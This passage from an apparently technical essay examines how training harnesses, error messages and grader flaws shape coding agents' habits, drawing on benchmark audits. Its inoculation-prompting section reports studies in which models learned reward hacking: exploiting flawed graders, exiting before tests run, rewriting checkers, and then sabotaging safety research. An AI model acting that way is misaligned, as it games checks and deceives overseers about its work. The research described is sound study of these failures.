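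The team also reduced the effect of small penalties by subtracting the group's average score from each rollout's score without dividing by the standard deviation. In the invoice example, where all eight rollouts succeed and four lose 0.1 for a stray field, the advantages would be +0.05 and −0.05 instead of +1 and −1. The team chose this method because dividing turns tiny differences in behaviour into large updates when every rollout is equally correct.

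In its simulated training, Cursor also keeps rollouts that exceed the maximum length. Some training methods ignore these because nobody knows how they would have ended. *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites one experiment in which ignoring them made outputs grow too quickly. The incentive resembles the one behind the broken calls, since a failing attempt receives no low score if it runs out of space. In small trials, Cursor saw no benefit from ignoring long rollouts.

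### Invented fields in Claude's edits

Ronacher's July 2026 investigation concerns a finished model in a harness that its developer did not make. The harness is Pi, an open-source coding agent whose edit tool accepts several replacements in one call. For the invoice task, a faulty call would look like this:

```json
{
  "path": "invoice.py",
  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "total = price",
      "newText": "total = price * quantity",
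      "requireUnique": true
    }
  ]
}
```

The call is correct except for `requireUnique`, which isn't in the schema. Pi rejects the call and prompts the model to retry. Ronacher saw this with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but not with older Claude models or the OpenAI Codex models he tried. In the faulty calls he inspected, the old and new text were correct down to the byte. The invented names varied widely and included `type`, `in_file`, `cost` and `oldText2`.

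The fault also depended on the conversation. Ronacher could not reproduce it with a fresh request to edit a file. He needed recordings from another user, Petr Baudis, in which the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem. When he continued Baudis's session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's calls failed. Removing the model's past reasoning from the conversation halved the rate, and constrained decoding eliminated the fault in his runs.

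The 20% comes from one user's session and is not an estimate of how often Claude makes this mistake in general. But if a strict interface rejected each edit independently at that rate, a task with ten edits would have an 89% chance of at least one rejection.

### What a forgiving harness could explain

Ronacher suspects Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code, its coding harness, or in something close to it. He looked through Claude Code's compressed source code and found that it repairs many mistakes in tool calls. It fixes broken Unicode sequences, converts values to the right type and accepts old names for some fields, such as `old_str` for `old_string`. It also removes unknown fields without telling the model. If a training harness did the same, a call with a stray field could still complete the task and earn full reward.

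The design of Claude Code's edit tool also fits this account. The tool takes a file path, the old text, the new text and an optional `replace_all`. Ronacher guesses that Opus learned to expect one optional field after the replacement text but has no learned name for it in Pi's schema, so it makes up a name each time. The invented field appears just after the model has closed a long piece of quoted code, when it has to either end the object or start another field.

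However, silent repair on average doesn't change how common stray fields are. It could explain why training didn't remove them, but something else must have introduced them or made them more frequent in the newer models.

Another possible cause is narrow training on one edit tool, which would not require silent repair. A model trained in a strict version of Claude Code would still get used to its flat layout and optional `replace_all` field, and might struggle with Pi's nested layout. Experiments with renamed actions found a related effect, but the agents kept using the old names. Claude invents new field names, and `replace_all` isn't among those Ronacher lists, so simple memorisation of Claude Code's field names does not fit well.

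It is also somewhat unclear how forgiving Claude Code is. *Peeking Into Claude Code* (2026) extracted the schemas from version 2.1.50 in February 2026. The file-reading tool's schema uses `strictObject`, which normally rejects unknown fields. This is compatible with Ronacher's finding, because the harness could remove such fields before the check, treat its edit tool differently, or have changed by July. But it shows that one permissive step in the code isn't enough to establish what happens to every call.

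### Other possible causes

The model's context may explain part of the fault, since removing past reasoning halved the failure rate. Earlier mistakes in a conversation can also spread. In *Claude Code (Opus 4.8) Silently Corrupts All Tool Calls*, edhiblemeer describes long Japanese-language sessions in which the opening markers of tool calls turned into nonsense words. The model then kept copying the corrupted calls already in the conversation. This fault differs from the invented fields, but it resembles the copying that Gumaan measured in small models. Copying can't explain the first mistake in a session, though, or why older Claude models performed better.

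The software that runs the model can also damage a call. In *Deterministic editToolCall JSON parse failure on cursor-agent*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reports that every edit call from Opus 4.7 lacked a comma when Amazon's cloud service ran the model, while the same calls worked every time on Google's. If that report is right, training can't have caused the difference. A failure that appears with a new model may therefore not come from its weights, though nothing suggests that this bug produced the varied and plausible field names Ronacher saw.

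Nested edit tools may simply be difficult. A programmer called trungutt examined 53 edit calls from several sessions in another agent harness and found that 11 (21%) were malformed, mostly because a bracket was extra or misplaced. trungutt blames the text being edited, because configuration files and scripts contain many brackets. The rate is close to Ronacher's, but these calls were broken JSON, while the calls in Pi had a valid structure and an extra field.

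Pi's schema was also fairly new. Pi-mono's *Changelog* (2026) records that Pi made the `edits` list its only format for replacements on 29 March 2026, about three months before Ronacher's investigation. The models had probably seen few examples of it in training, which makes the fault less surprising. However, the older models, which had no more experience of the format, did not invent fields.

The best explanation may therefore combine several of these causes. Long conversations and difficult, unfamiliar schemas create opportunities for the mistake, and the newer models have a stronger tendency to make it. Ronacher's tests support the role of context and show that constrained decoding prevents the mistake, but they don't show whether the tendency came from silent repair, narrow training or some other change between model generations.

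### What would confirm the cause

Outsiders could test part of the hypothesis by counting stray fields in the newer models' calls to Claude Code's own edit tool. *Peeking Into Claude Code* used a short script to record the model's raw responses before the harness processed them, and the same method could capture these calls. If stray fields were common there, the harness would be hiding a general habit, as Ronacher's account suggests. If they were rare there but common in Pi, narrow training would be the better explanation.

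Only Anthropic can check the training itself. It knows which harnesses it used, whether they removed unknown fields, and whether those fields became more frequent during training. It could also train two copies of one model, one with a harness that removes unknown fields and one with a harness that rejects them, and then compare the copies in Pi.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the hypothesis. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked how much the Claude Code team works with the people who train the models. Cat Wu, a member of the team, answered that the two groups work closely and often discuss what the next models should be able to do. This makes it more plausible that the company trains with its own product in mind, but her answer did not cover the training harness.

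Other users of Pi have informally described similar failures, but there seems to be no controlled replication. By November 2026, the changelog for Claude Code (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.2 and included advice for users of Opus 4.8's fast mode to move to Opus 5.5, but there appear to be no published tests of these later models on Pi's edit tool. Comparing them with earlier models would be informative even without access to the training data. If the fault vanished in Opus 5.5, it would be more likely to have come from a correctable detail of training than from specialisation in general.

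Pi's developers have made their harness both stricter and more lenient. Version 0.84.2 added experimental constrained decoding for Pi's main tools, which should block invented fields, but it also accepts a single edit that isn't wrapped in a list. Pi was already silently converting edits from its former format to the new one when a user resumed an old session. These repairs are convenient for users, but if someone trained a model on Pi sessions, the repairs could preserve the kind of sloppiness that Ronacher attributes to Claude Code.

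### Testimony about faulty environments

People who build and buy training environments describe other ways a faulty interface can teach a bad habit. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, by Auriel W, describes environments that fail without any visible refusal. The post draws on years of reading training rollouts, including work on Google's Gemini models.

In one example, a sales agent works with a simulated customer database that sometimes returns data from several minutes earlier. The agent acts sensibly on what it sees, but its action is wrong for the current state of the database, so it receives a low score. It learns to send generic emails and avoid the sales pipeline, where the correct workflow was, even though none of its calls were invalid. The agent can't distinguish old data from current data, so it can't learn to use the tool only when the data are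 reliable.

How often the data must be out of date for this to happen depends on how much reward the alternative earns. Suppose the correct workflow succeeds 90% of the time with current data and never with old data, while sending emails earns 0.5 on average. Avoiding the workflow earns more only if over 44% of episodes have old data. At 5%, the correct workflow still earns 0.855. Auriel W treats an environment failure rate above 5% as a sign of a broken harness. That is a reasonable threshold for repairs, but rare and evenly spread faults would seldom change which policy is best. Faults that appear mainly when the system is busy could do more damage, because they may be concentrated in the tasks that make the most calls.

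A harness can be too lenient in how it handles timeouts. If a tool takes too long and the harness silently returns a default value, the agent gets what looks like a successful result. According to Auriel W, a model trained this way learns that the action always works and never learns to retry.

Barber and Denain interviewed nine people for Epoch AI and received written answers from nine more, including staff of companies that sell environments and researchers at AI laboratories. One laboratory researcher complained that many environments are buggy, hastily generated copies of websites that are useless for training. Several interviewees said the main difficulty was managing quality at scale.

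The interviewees worried more about graders that reward the wrong thing than about parsers that reject too much. Their most consistent concern was reward hacking, such as when a coding agent looks up the solution in later versions of the repository. They also saw the opposite risk in tasks with a 0% success rate. One founder wanted a person to solve such a task without seeing the answer, because otherwise nobody knows whether it is hard or impossible. Barber and Denain add that a task typically costs $200 to $2,000 and that one company estimates training on it uses about $2,400 of computing power, so a faulty task can waste more money than it cost to build.

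These reports are testimony without controls. Auriel W gives no measurements from a model trained in the same environment before and after a repair. Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees were unnamed, some sell environments and stand to gain if buyers value quality, and the interviews covered the industry in general rather than interface strictness. The accounts are good evidence that these faults occur and that experienced people take them seriously, but not of how often a fault changes what a policy learns.

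Auriel W's advice also conflicts with Cursor's experience. The post recommends flagging episodes in which the environment broke and excluding them from training, since losing an episode is better than learning from a false score. Cursor excluded episodes with broken calls, and Composer learned to produce such calls. Whether to discard an episode depends on what caused the failure. The trainer can discard episodes hit by random outages because the policy can't exploit them, but the policy produces malformed calls itself, so discarding those episodes gives it a way to avoid a bad score.

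Some failures fall in between, such as a server that crashes because the agent sent it too many requests. A trainer who discards those episodes treats the policy's behaviour as bad luck. Discarding and silent repair both look neutral because neither penalises the model, yet each changes which actions are worth taking, just as a refusal does. A developer can watch for this problem by comparing the share of rollouts discarded on easy and hard tasks. Hard tasks may always have a higher share because they take more steps, but if the gap widens during training while the environment stays the same, the policy may be learning to cause the failures.

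## Task audits and the case for designing around what the agent knows

Practitioners' accounts show that faulty environments exist, but not how common the faults are. Audits give a better idea, because reviewers check a set of tasks to see whether the grader would accept every correct solution. They have found many tasks that an agent can pass only by guessing something the task description leaves out. Most published audits cover benchmarks, not training environments, so they show how often designers make this mistake but not what a policy learns from it.

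### Hidden tests with unstated requirements

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of a problem and the code as it was before the fix, and its repair counts if it passes tests that the agent can't see. These tests came with the original programmers' fix, so some check for details specific to that fix. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to weed out unfair ones.

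That review missed a lot. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%):

- 49 tasks (35.5%) had tests that were too narrow, so they required one particular implementation and rejected other correct ones.
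- 26 tasks (18.8%) had tests that were too wide, so they checked behaviour that the description didn't mention.
- 7 tasks (5.1%) had other faults.

In one of the narrow cases, the agent has to make a diagram-drawing program read Python's type hints. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function the original programmer happened to write. The description never mentions it, so a correct repair without a function of that name fails with an import error. In one of the wide cases, the original fix dealt with three bug reports, but the description contains only one. Models often fixed that bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

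OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If no agent could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

Some models still pass such tasks because they have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included details from the release notes of the version that introduced it. OpenAI no longer reports scores on the benchmark and has not published a corrected version. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

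In training, a test like this would reward a lucky guess or a good memory. Suppose eight rollouts all repair the diagram program and one happens to name its function `get_annotation`. Under GRPO, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, although all eight did what the description asked.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) audited all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 with automated checks and a language-model reviewer, and found defects in 28 of them (31%). After the repairs, scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but the agents' ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958). A flawed benchmark can therefore still show which agent is better. Such defects do more harm in training, because a task that rejects every correct solution provides either no signal or a reward for an incorrect solution that passes.

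### A correct number with too few digits

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, then 95% after an Anthropic researcher found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…".

It would be easy to conclude that bad grading had cost the model 53 points, but most of the rise came from a different harness. The benchmark's developers separate the two effects in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

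| Harness | Grading | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, the developers' own | Original | 42% |
| Claude Code | Original | 78% |
| Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 95% |

The corrections account for 17 points. The developers accepted the model's answers on eight tasks after checking them by hand, and removed a ninth because its dataset was no longer online. These nine are a fifth of the benchmark's 45 tasks. Each score comes from a single run, according to the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, so chance may account for a few of the points the harness appears to have added.

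The grader's rule had looked reasonable. The developers ran each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should usually fall. If the three results have mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the standard formula gives

$$\bar{x} \pm 4.30\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}} \approx \bar{x} \pm 4.97\,s$$

Results of 96.0, 96.1 and 96.2 have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the grader would accept anything from about 95.6 to 96.6. But if the program returns 96.124991 every time, the standard deviation is zero and the grader accepts only that number. Because the rule allowed only for randomness in the results, the grader would reject an answer rounded to 96.12.

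Nobody had noticed the grading flaw because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new, so few of them got far enough for it to matter. Rule-based mathematics graders have the same weakness and reject more correct answers as models improve.

Anthropic describes other mismatches between instructions and graders. One Terminal-Bench task asked for a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests checked a particular location. Some tasks from the evaluation group METR asked agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. Training on such tasks would reward agents for ignoring instructions.

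### Checking a task step by step

Anthropic recommends that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on any attempt, and that they should be able to pass the task themselves. The description should make clear everything the grader checks. Buchanan and colleagues also found tests that check too little, so a sound task must also test everything its description requires.

These conditions concern the final grade, but an agent can fail long before that because of a refused call. A designer can look for such problems by asking four questions about each step:

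1. What does the right action depend on that the agent can't see?
2. What has the agent seen so far?
3. Which different situations would produce the same message?
4. Could a competent person with the same information succeed?

The second and third questions are informal ways to ask about the agent's information state and aliasing. The fourth is for deciding, from the answers, whether the step is fair.

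Suppose a user asks an agent to book the Oak room for 4 March 2026. The tool `book_room` has two fields, `room` and `date`, and the schema describes both only as strings. The server parses dates as day/month/year and rejects any other format, but this is undocumented. It returns "Invalid request" after every rejection and "Booked" after every success.

| Step | What the agent can't see | What it has seen | Situations with the same message | Could a person succeed? |
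|---|---|---|---|---|
| First call | The date format | The user's request and the schema | None yet | Only by guessing |
| After "Invalid request" | The reason for the refusal | Its own call and the error | Wrong format, unknown room, room already taken | Only by trial and error |
| After "Booked" | The day that the server booked | Its own call and the confirmation | 4 March and 3 April | Not reliably |

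The last row is the easiest to overlook. If the agent writes 4 March with the month first, as `03/04/2026`, the server books the room for 3 April and reports success.

Suppose the agent picks at random from `2026-03-04`, `04/03/2026` and `03/04/2026`, tries one of the other two after a refusal, and stops when it reads "Booked". Its first attempt has an equal chance of booking the right day, booking the wrong day, or being refused. Half of its second attempts book the right day, so its overall success rate is 50%.

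Putting the format in the error message would help only after a refusal and would raise the success rate to 67%. Putting it in the schema would prevent all three kinds of failure, if the agent reads it. A confirmation such as "Booked Oak for Wednesday 4 March 2026" would let the agent notice a wrong booking, but the agent would also need a way to cancel it.

Making the interface more lenient would not solve this problem. A parser that accepted every layout and guessed which number was the month would never refuse a date, but it would sometimes book the wrong day. A documented rule that accepts only dates written like `2026-03-04` would be strict and much safer. The proposal is to tell the agent what it needs to know. It leaves open how many forms of a call the interface should accept.

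Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives similar advice. It suggests describing a tool as one would to a new colleague, including special formats and terms that the tool's developer takes for granted. Field names should be unambiguous, such as `user_id` instead of `user`, and strict data models should enforce the documented inputs. Error messages should explain what to change, and graders should not reject correct answers over punctuation or phrasing. The company treats frequent invalid arguments as a sign that a tool's description may be unclear. In one case, Claude kept adding "2025" to its web searches, which made the results worse, until Anthropic improved the search tool's description.

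This advice comes from Anthropic's work with finished models and includes few measurements, so it doesn't show what agents learn when trained with better tools. Training could hide the fault in the booking task. Because the server's format never changes, rollouts that put the day first earn more reward, and the policy learns that order without documentation. Its success rate approaches 100%, but it has memorised one server's convention and may book the wrong dates on a server that reads the month first.

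Anthropic considers a success rate of zero over many attempts a likely sign of a broken task. Such tasks are a good place to start an audit, but a designer who checked only those would miss the booking task once the policy had memorised the format. GPT-5.2's success with `edit_only` could have hidden a fault in the same way.

### Telling a model that a shortcut is allowed

Besides facts about the tool, information in the prompt about an action can affect what a policy learns when that action is rewarded. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that some undesirable behaviour is acceptable, or even ask for it, and then remove the instruction after training.

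The best-known test of this is a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which used the company's production reinforcement learning set-up. Its main finding, as summarised in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), was that models that learned to exploit flawed graders in coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, for instance by sabotaging safety research. When the system prompt presented the exploits as acceptable, the models still used them but misbehaved much less in other situations.

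Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, put the reduction at 75 to 90%. They also report that when the Anthropic researchers instead added the permission to finished recordings and fine-tuned a model on them, the misbehaviour persisted, especially in agentic tasks. The model apparently has to see the permission while it is producing the attempts.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming tasks with deliberately incorrect tests, modelled on *ImpossibleBench*. The prompt hinted at two exploits, one of which was ending the program before the tests ran. By the end, models that learned the exploits used them almost every time. They also behaved worse in evaluations unrelated to programming, such as one that gave them a chance to frame a colleague. Training on tests that no honest solution can pass can therefore worsen behaviour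 outside programming, at least when the prompt points to the exploits. When the prompt also included the line "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models behaved about as well in those evaluations as models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same idea in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented such exploits as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to describe the exploits favourably, but after reinforcement learning its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents. They also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues in which inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit, so the method doesn't work with every model or set-up.

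Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offer a clue to how the technique works. They fine-tuned models on programs that passed one visible test but failed otherwise. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the models wrote correct programs more often once the request was removed. Unrelated instructions worked much less well. In most of their experiments, the best prompts were ones that made the model misbehave even before fine-tuning.

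A simple calculation fits that pattern. If a model would already take a shortcut with probability $p$, one training example of the shortcut raises its score in proportion to $1-p$. If the request raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9, for example, the change falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so there is less to carry over to other prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, because some prompts worked on a base model even though they had not made it misbehave before training.

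An error message might have a similar effect, since it can also explain why an action made sense. Suppose an edit tool is down and the agent succeeds by using the command line instead. If the error was "Edit tool unavailable during maintenance", the policy could learn to switch tools during maintenance. If it was just "Error", the policy might learn that the edit tool isn't worth using.

That is only a prediction. Unlike inoculation prompts, which come before the action in every rollout and concern what is allowed, error messages come after a failed call, appear only in some rollouts and mostly concern facts. The experiments also measured misconduct, not retries or tool avoidance. In small models, the text of a failed call can influence the model more than any explanation next to it. Inoculation prompting is therefore good evidence that context can change what a policy learns from a reward,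 but weak evidence that better error messages would prevent any particular bad habit.

The exact wording can also matter more than it should. Wichers and colleagues found that changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made the instruction much less effective against flattery. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they later used the same prompt with unrelated questions, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own outputs and 21.6% if on another model's. In a different experiment, prompts with the opposite meaning sometimes brought back the unwanted behaviour. A policy trained with error messages might likewise react to familiar phrases instead of their meaning, which is a reason to vary the messages' wording.

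Removing the source of a bad behavior may work better than countering it with inoculation prompting. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles along with the files that checked the answers, so a model could either solve the puzzle or change the check. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on another model's solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated. After reinforcement learning, it cheated 96% of the time. Inoculation prompting almost eliminated the cheating once the inoculation instruction was removed, but puzzle-solving got worse early in training and recovered only partly. Removing the cheating examples beforehand kept cheating near zero and led to the highest rate of real solutions, about 78%.

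### Which uncertainty to keep

Real systems often return terse errors such as "Invalid request", and an agent that has only seen helpful errors may not cope with them. This is a good reason to keep some vague messages in training, but it only justifies uncertainty that the agent will also face in use, not gaps that the designer created by accident.

| What the agent doesn't know | Will it face this in use? | What the designer can do |
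|---|---|---|
| Whether a request took effect before a timeout | Yes | Keep the uncertainty and reward checking before a retry |
| What a user meant by an ambiguous request | Yes | Keep it and give credit for a good question |
| Why a real service refused a call | Often | Keep the terse message if the agent has a way to investigate |
| A function name that only the hidden tests use | No | State the name or change the tests |
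| Whether to reach a target score or exceed it | No | Make the grader match the instructions |
| How many decimals an answer needs | Rarely | State the precision or accept rounded answers |

An agent can make a sensible choice under real uncertainty and still fail through bad luck. Over many rollouts, training will favour that choice if it succeeds more often than the alternatives. But if a hidden rule makes the sensible choice fail every time, more rollouts only train the agent further to avoid it.

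Terse error messages from real services are the hardest case. A developer who controls the service can improve the messages, and the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol made this possible by letting models read validation errors. But anyone training agents for other people's services has to expect bad messages, so a mixture of terse and informative errors seems better than either alone, although the best proportion is unknown.

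### Help without dependence, leaks or loopholes

An agent can come to depend on help from its interface. The μRTS agents went back to choosing invalid units when their mask was removed, and a list of valid actions may have had a similar effect in BabyAI. In *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, Bercovich recommends giving an agent enough information to understand the desired result without turning the task into a tutorial.

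The same standard can apply to error messages. "Dates must be day/month/year" states a rule that the agent still has to apply, while "Send 04/03/2026" gives it the corrected value. Designers can also withhold the more helpful message in some rollouts and compare the agent's success with and without it to see whether the agent has become dependent on it.

Detailed error messages can also reveal the answer. If a wrong answer produces the message "Expected 96.124991", the agent can copy the number without doing the work. An agent told only "too high" or "too low" can still find any whole number from 1 to 1,000 within ten guesses, because each reply can rule out at least half of the remaining numbers.

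The remedy is to separate the rules of the interface from the contents of the grader. The harness can list permitted fields, date formats and the required precision, all of which belong in the task description anyway, without revealing anything about reference answers or hidden tests. The two can't always be separated cleanly. Adding `get_annotation` to the description of the repair task would make the task fair, but would also reveal part of the original programmer's design. Rewriting the tests to check the finished diagram would avoid this, but would take more work.

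Tolerant graders can also be a problem, because they may pass agents that haven't solved the task. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that agents can pass customer-service tasks in *τ*-bench by doing nothing or by listing every possible answer.

A rule for rounded numbers could have a similar loophole. Suppose the grader accepts an answer if its error is at most half a unit in the last place given. The answer "96.12" differs from 96.124991 by 0.004991, just under the limit of 0.005. But an agent could answer "100" and claim to have rounded to the nearest hundred, which would allow an error of 50. The grader should therefore require a minimum precision, and the task has to state it.

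Tolerance is safest when it covers only differences that wouldn't matter to the user. Before training, a designer can test the grader with one dummy agent that does nothing and another that submits every plausible answer. Neither should earn any reward unless doing nothing is the right response.

### Finding out as a skill

Working out how an unfamiliar system behaves is a valuable skill, and an agent that always gets complete documentation has little reason to practise it. Under the question about a competent person, the designer can leave facts out of the prompt as long as the agent can discover what it needs.

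In the booking task, the designer could leave the date format undocumented and add a tool that lists existing bookings. If the list included a booking for `31/03/2026`, a careful person who checked it before making the call would get the date right, because there is no thirty-first month and so the day must come first. A booking for `05/05/2026` would not help, since it reads the same in either order. The repair task has no such solution, because the original programmer introduced `get_annotation` as part of the fix, and searching the earlier code would not show that the tests need it.

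The agent also needs a reason to check the date format. If every training server puts the day first, the policy can memorise that format and skip the check. If half the servers put the month first, guessing earns 0.5 on average, while checking earns 1 minus the penalty for the extra call. Checking is then better as long as the penalty is less than half the task reward.

Even a well-designed incentive may not be enough if the policy never tries the useful action. In Li and Shi's task with the protected file, for example, the model needed a demonstration before it looked up the permissions. A designer who wants to train investigation may therefore need to start with a few recorded examples of it, or with easier tasks in which the agent sometimes finds the information by chance.
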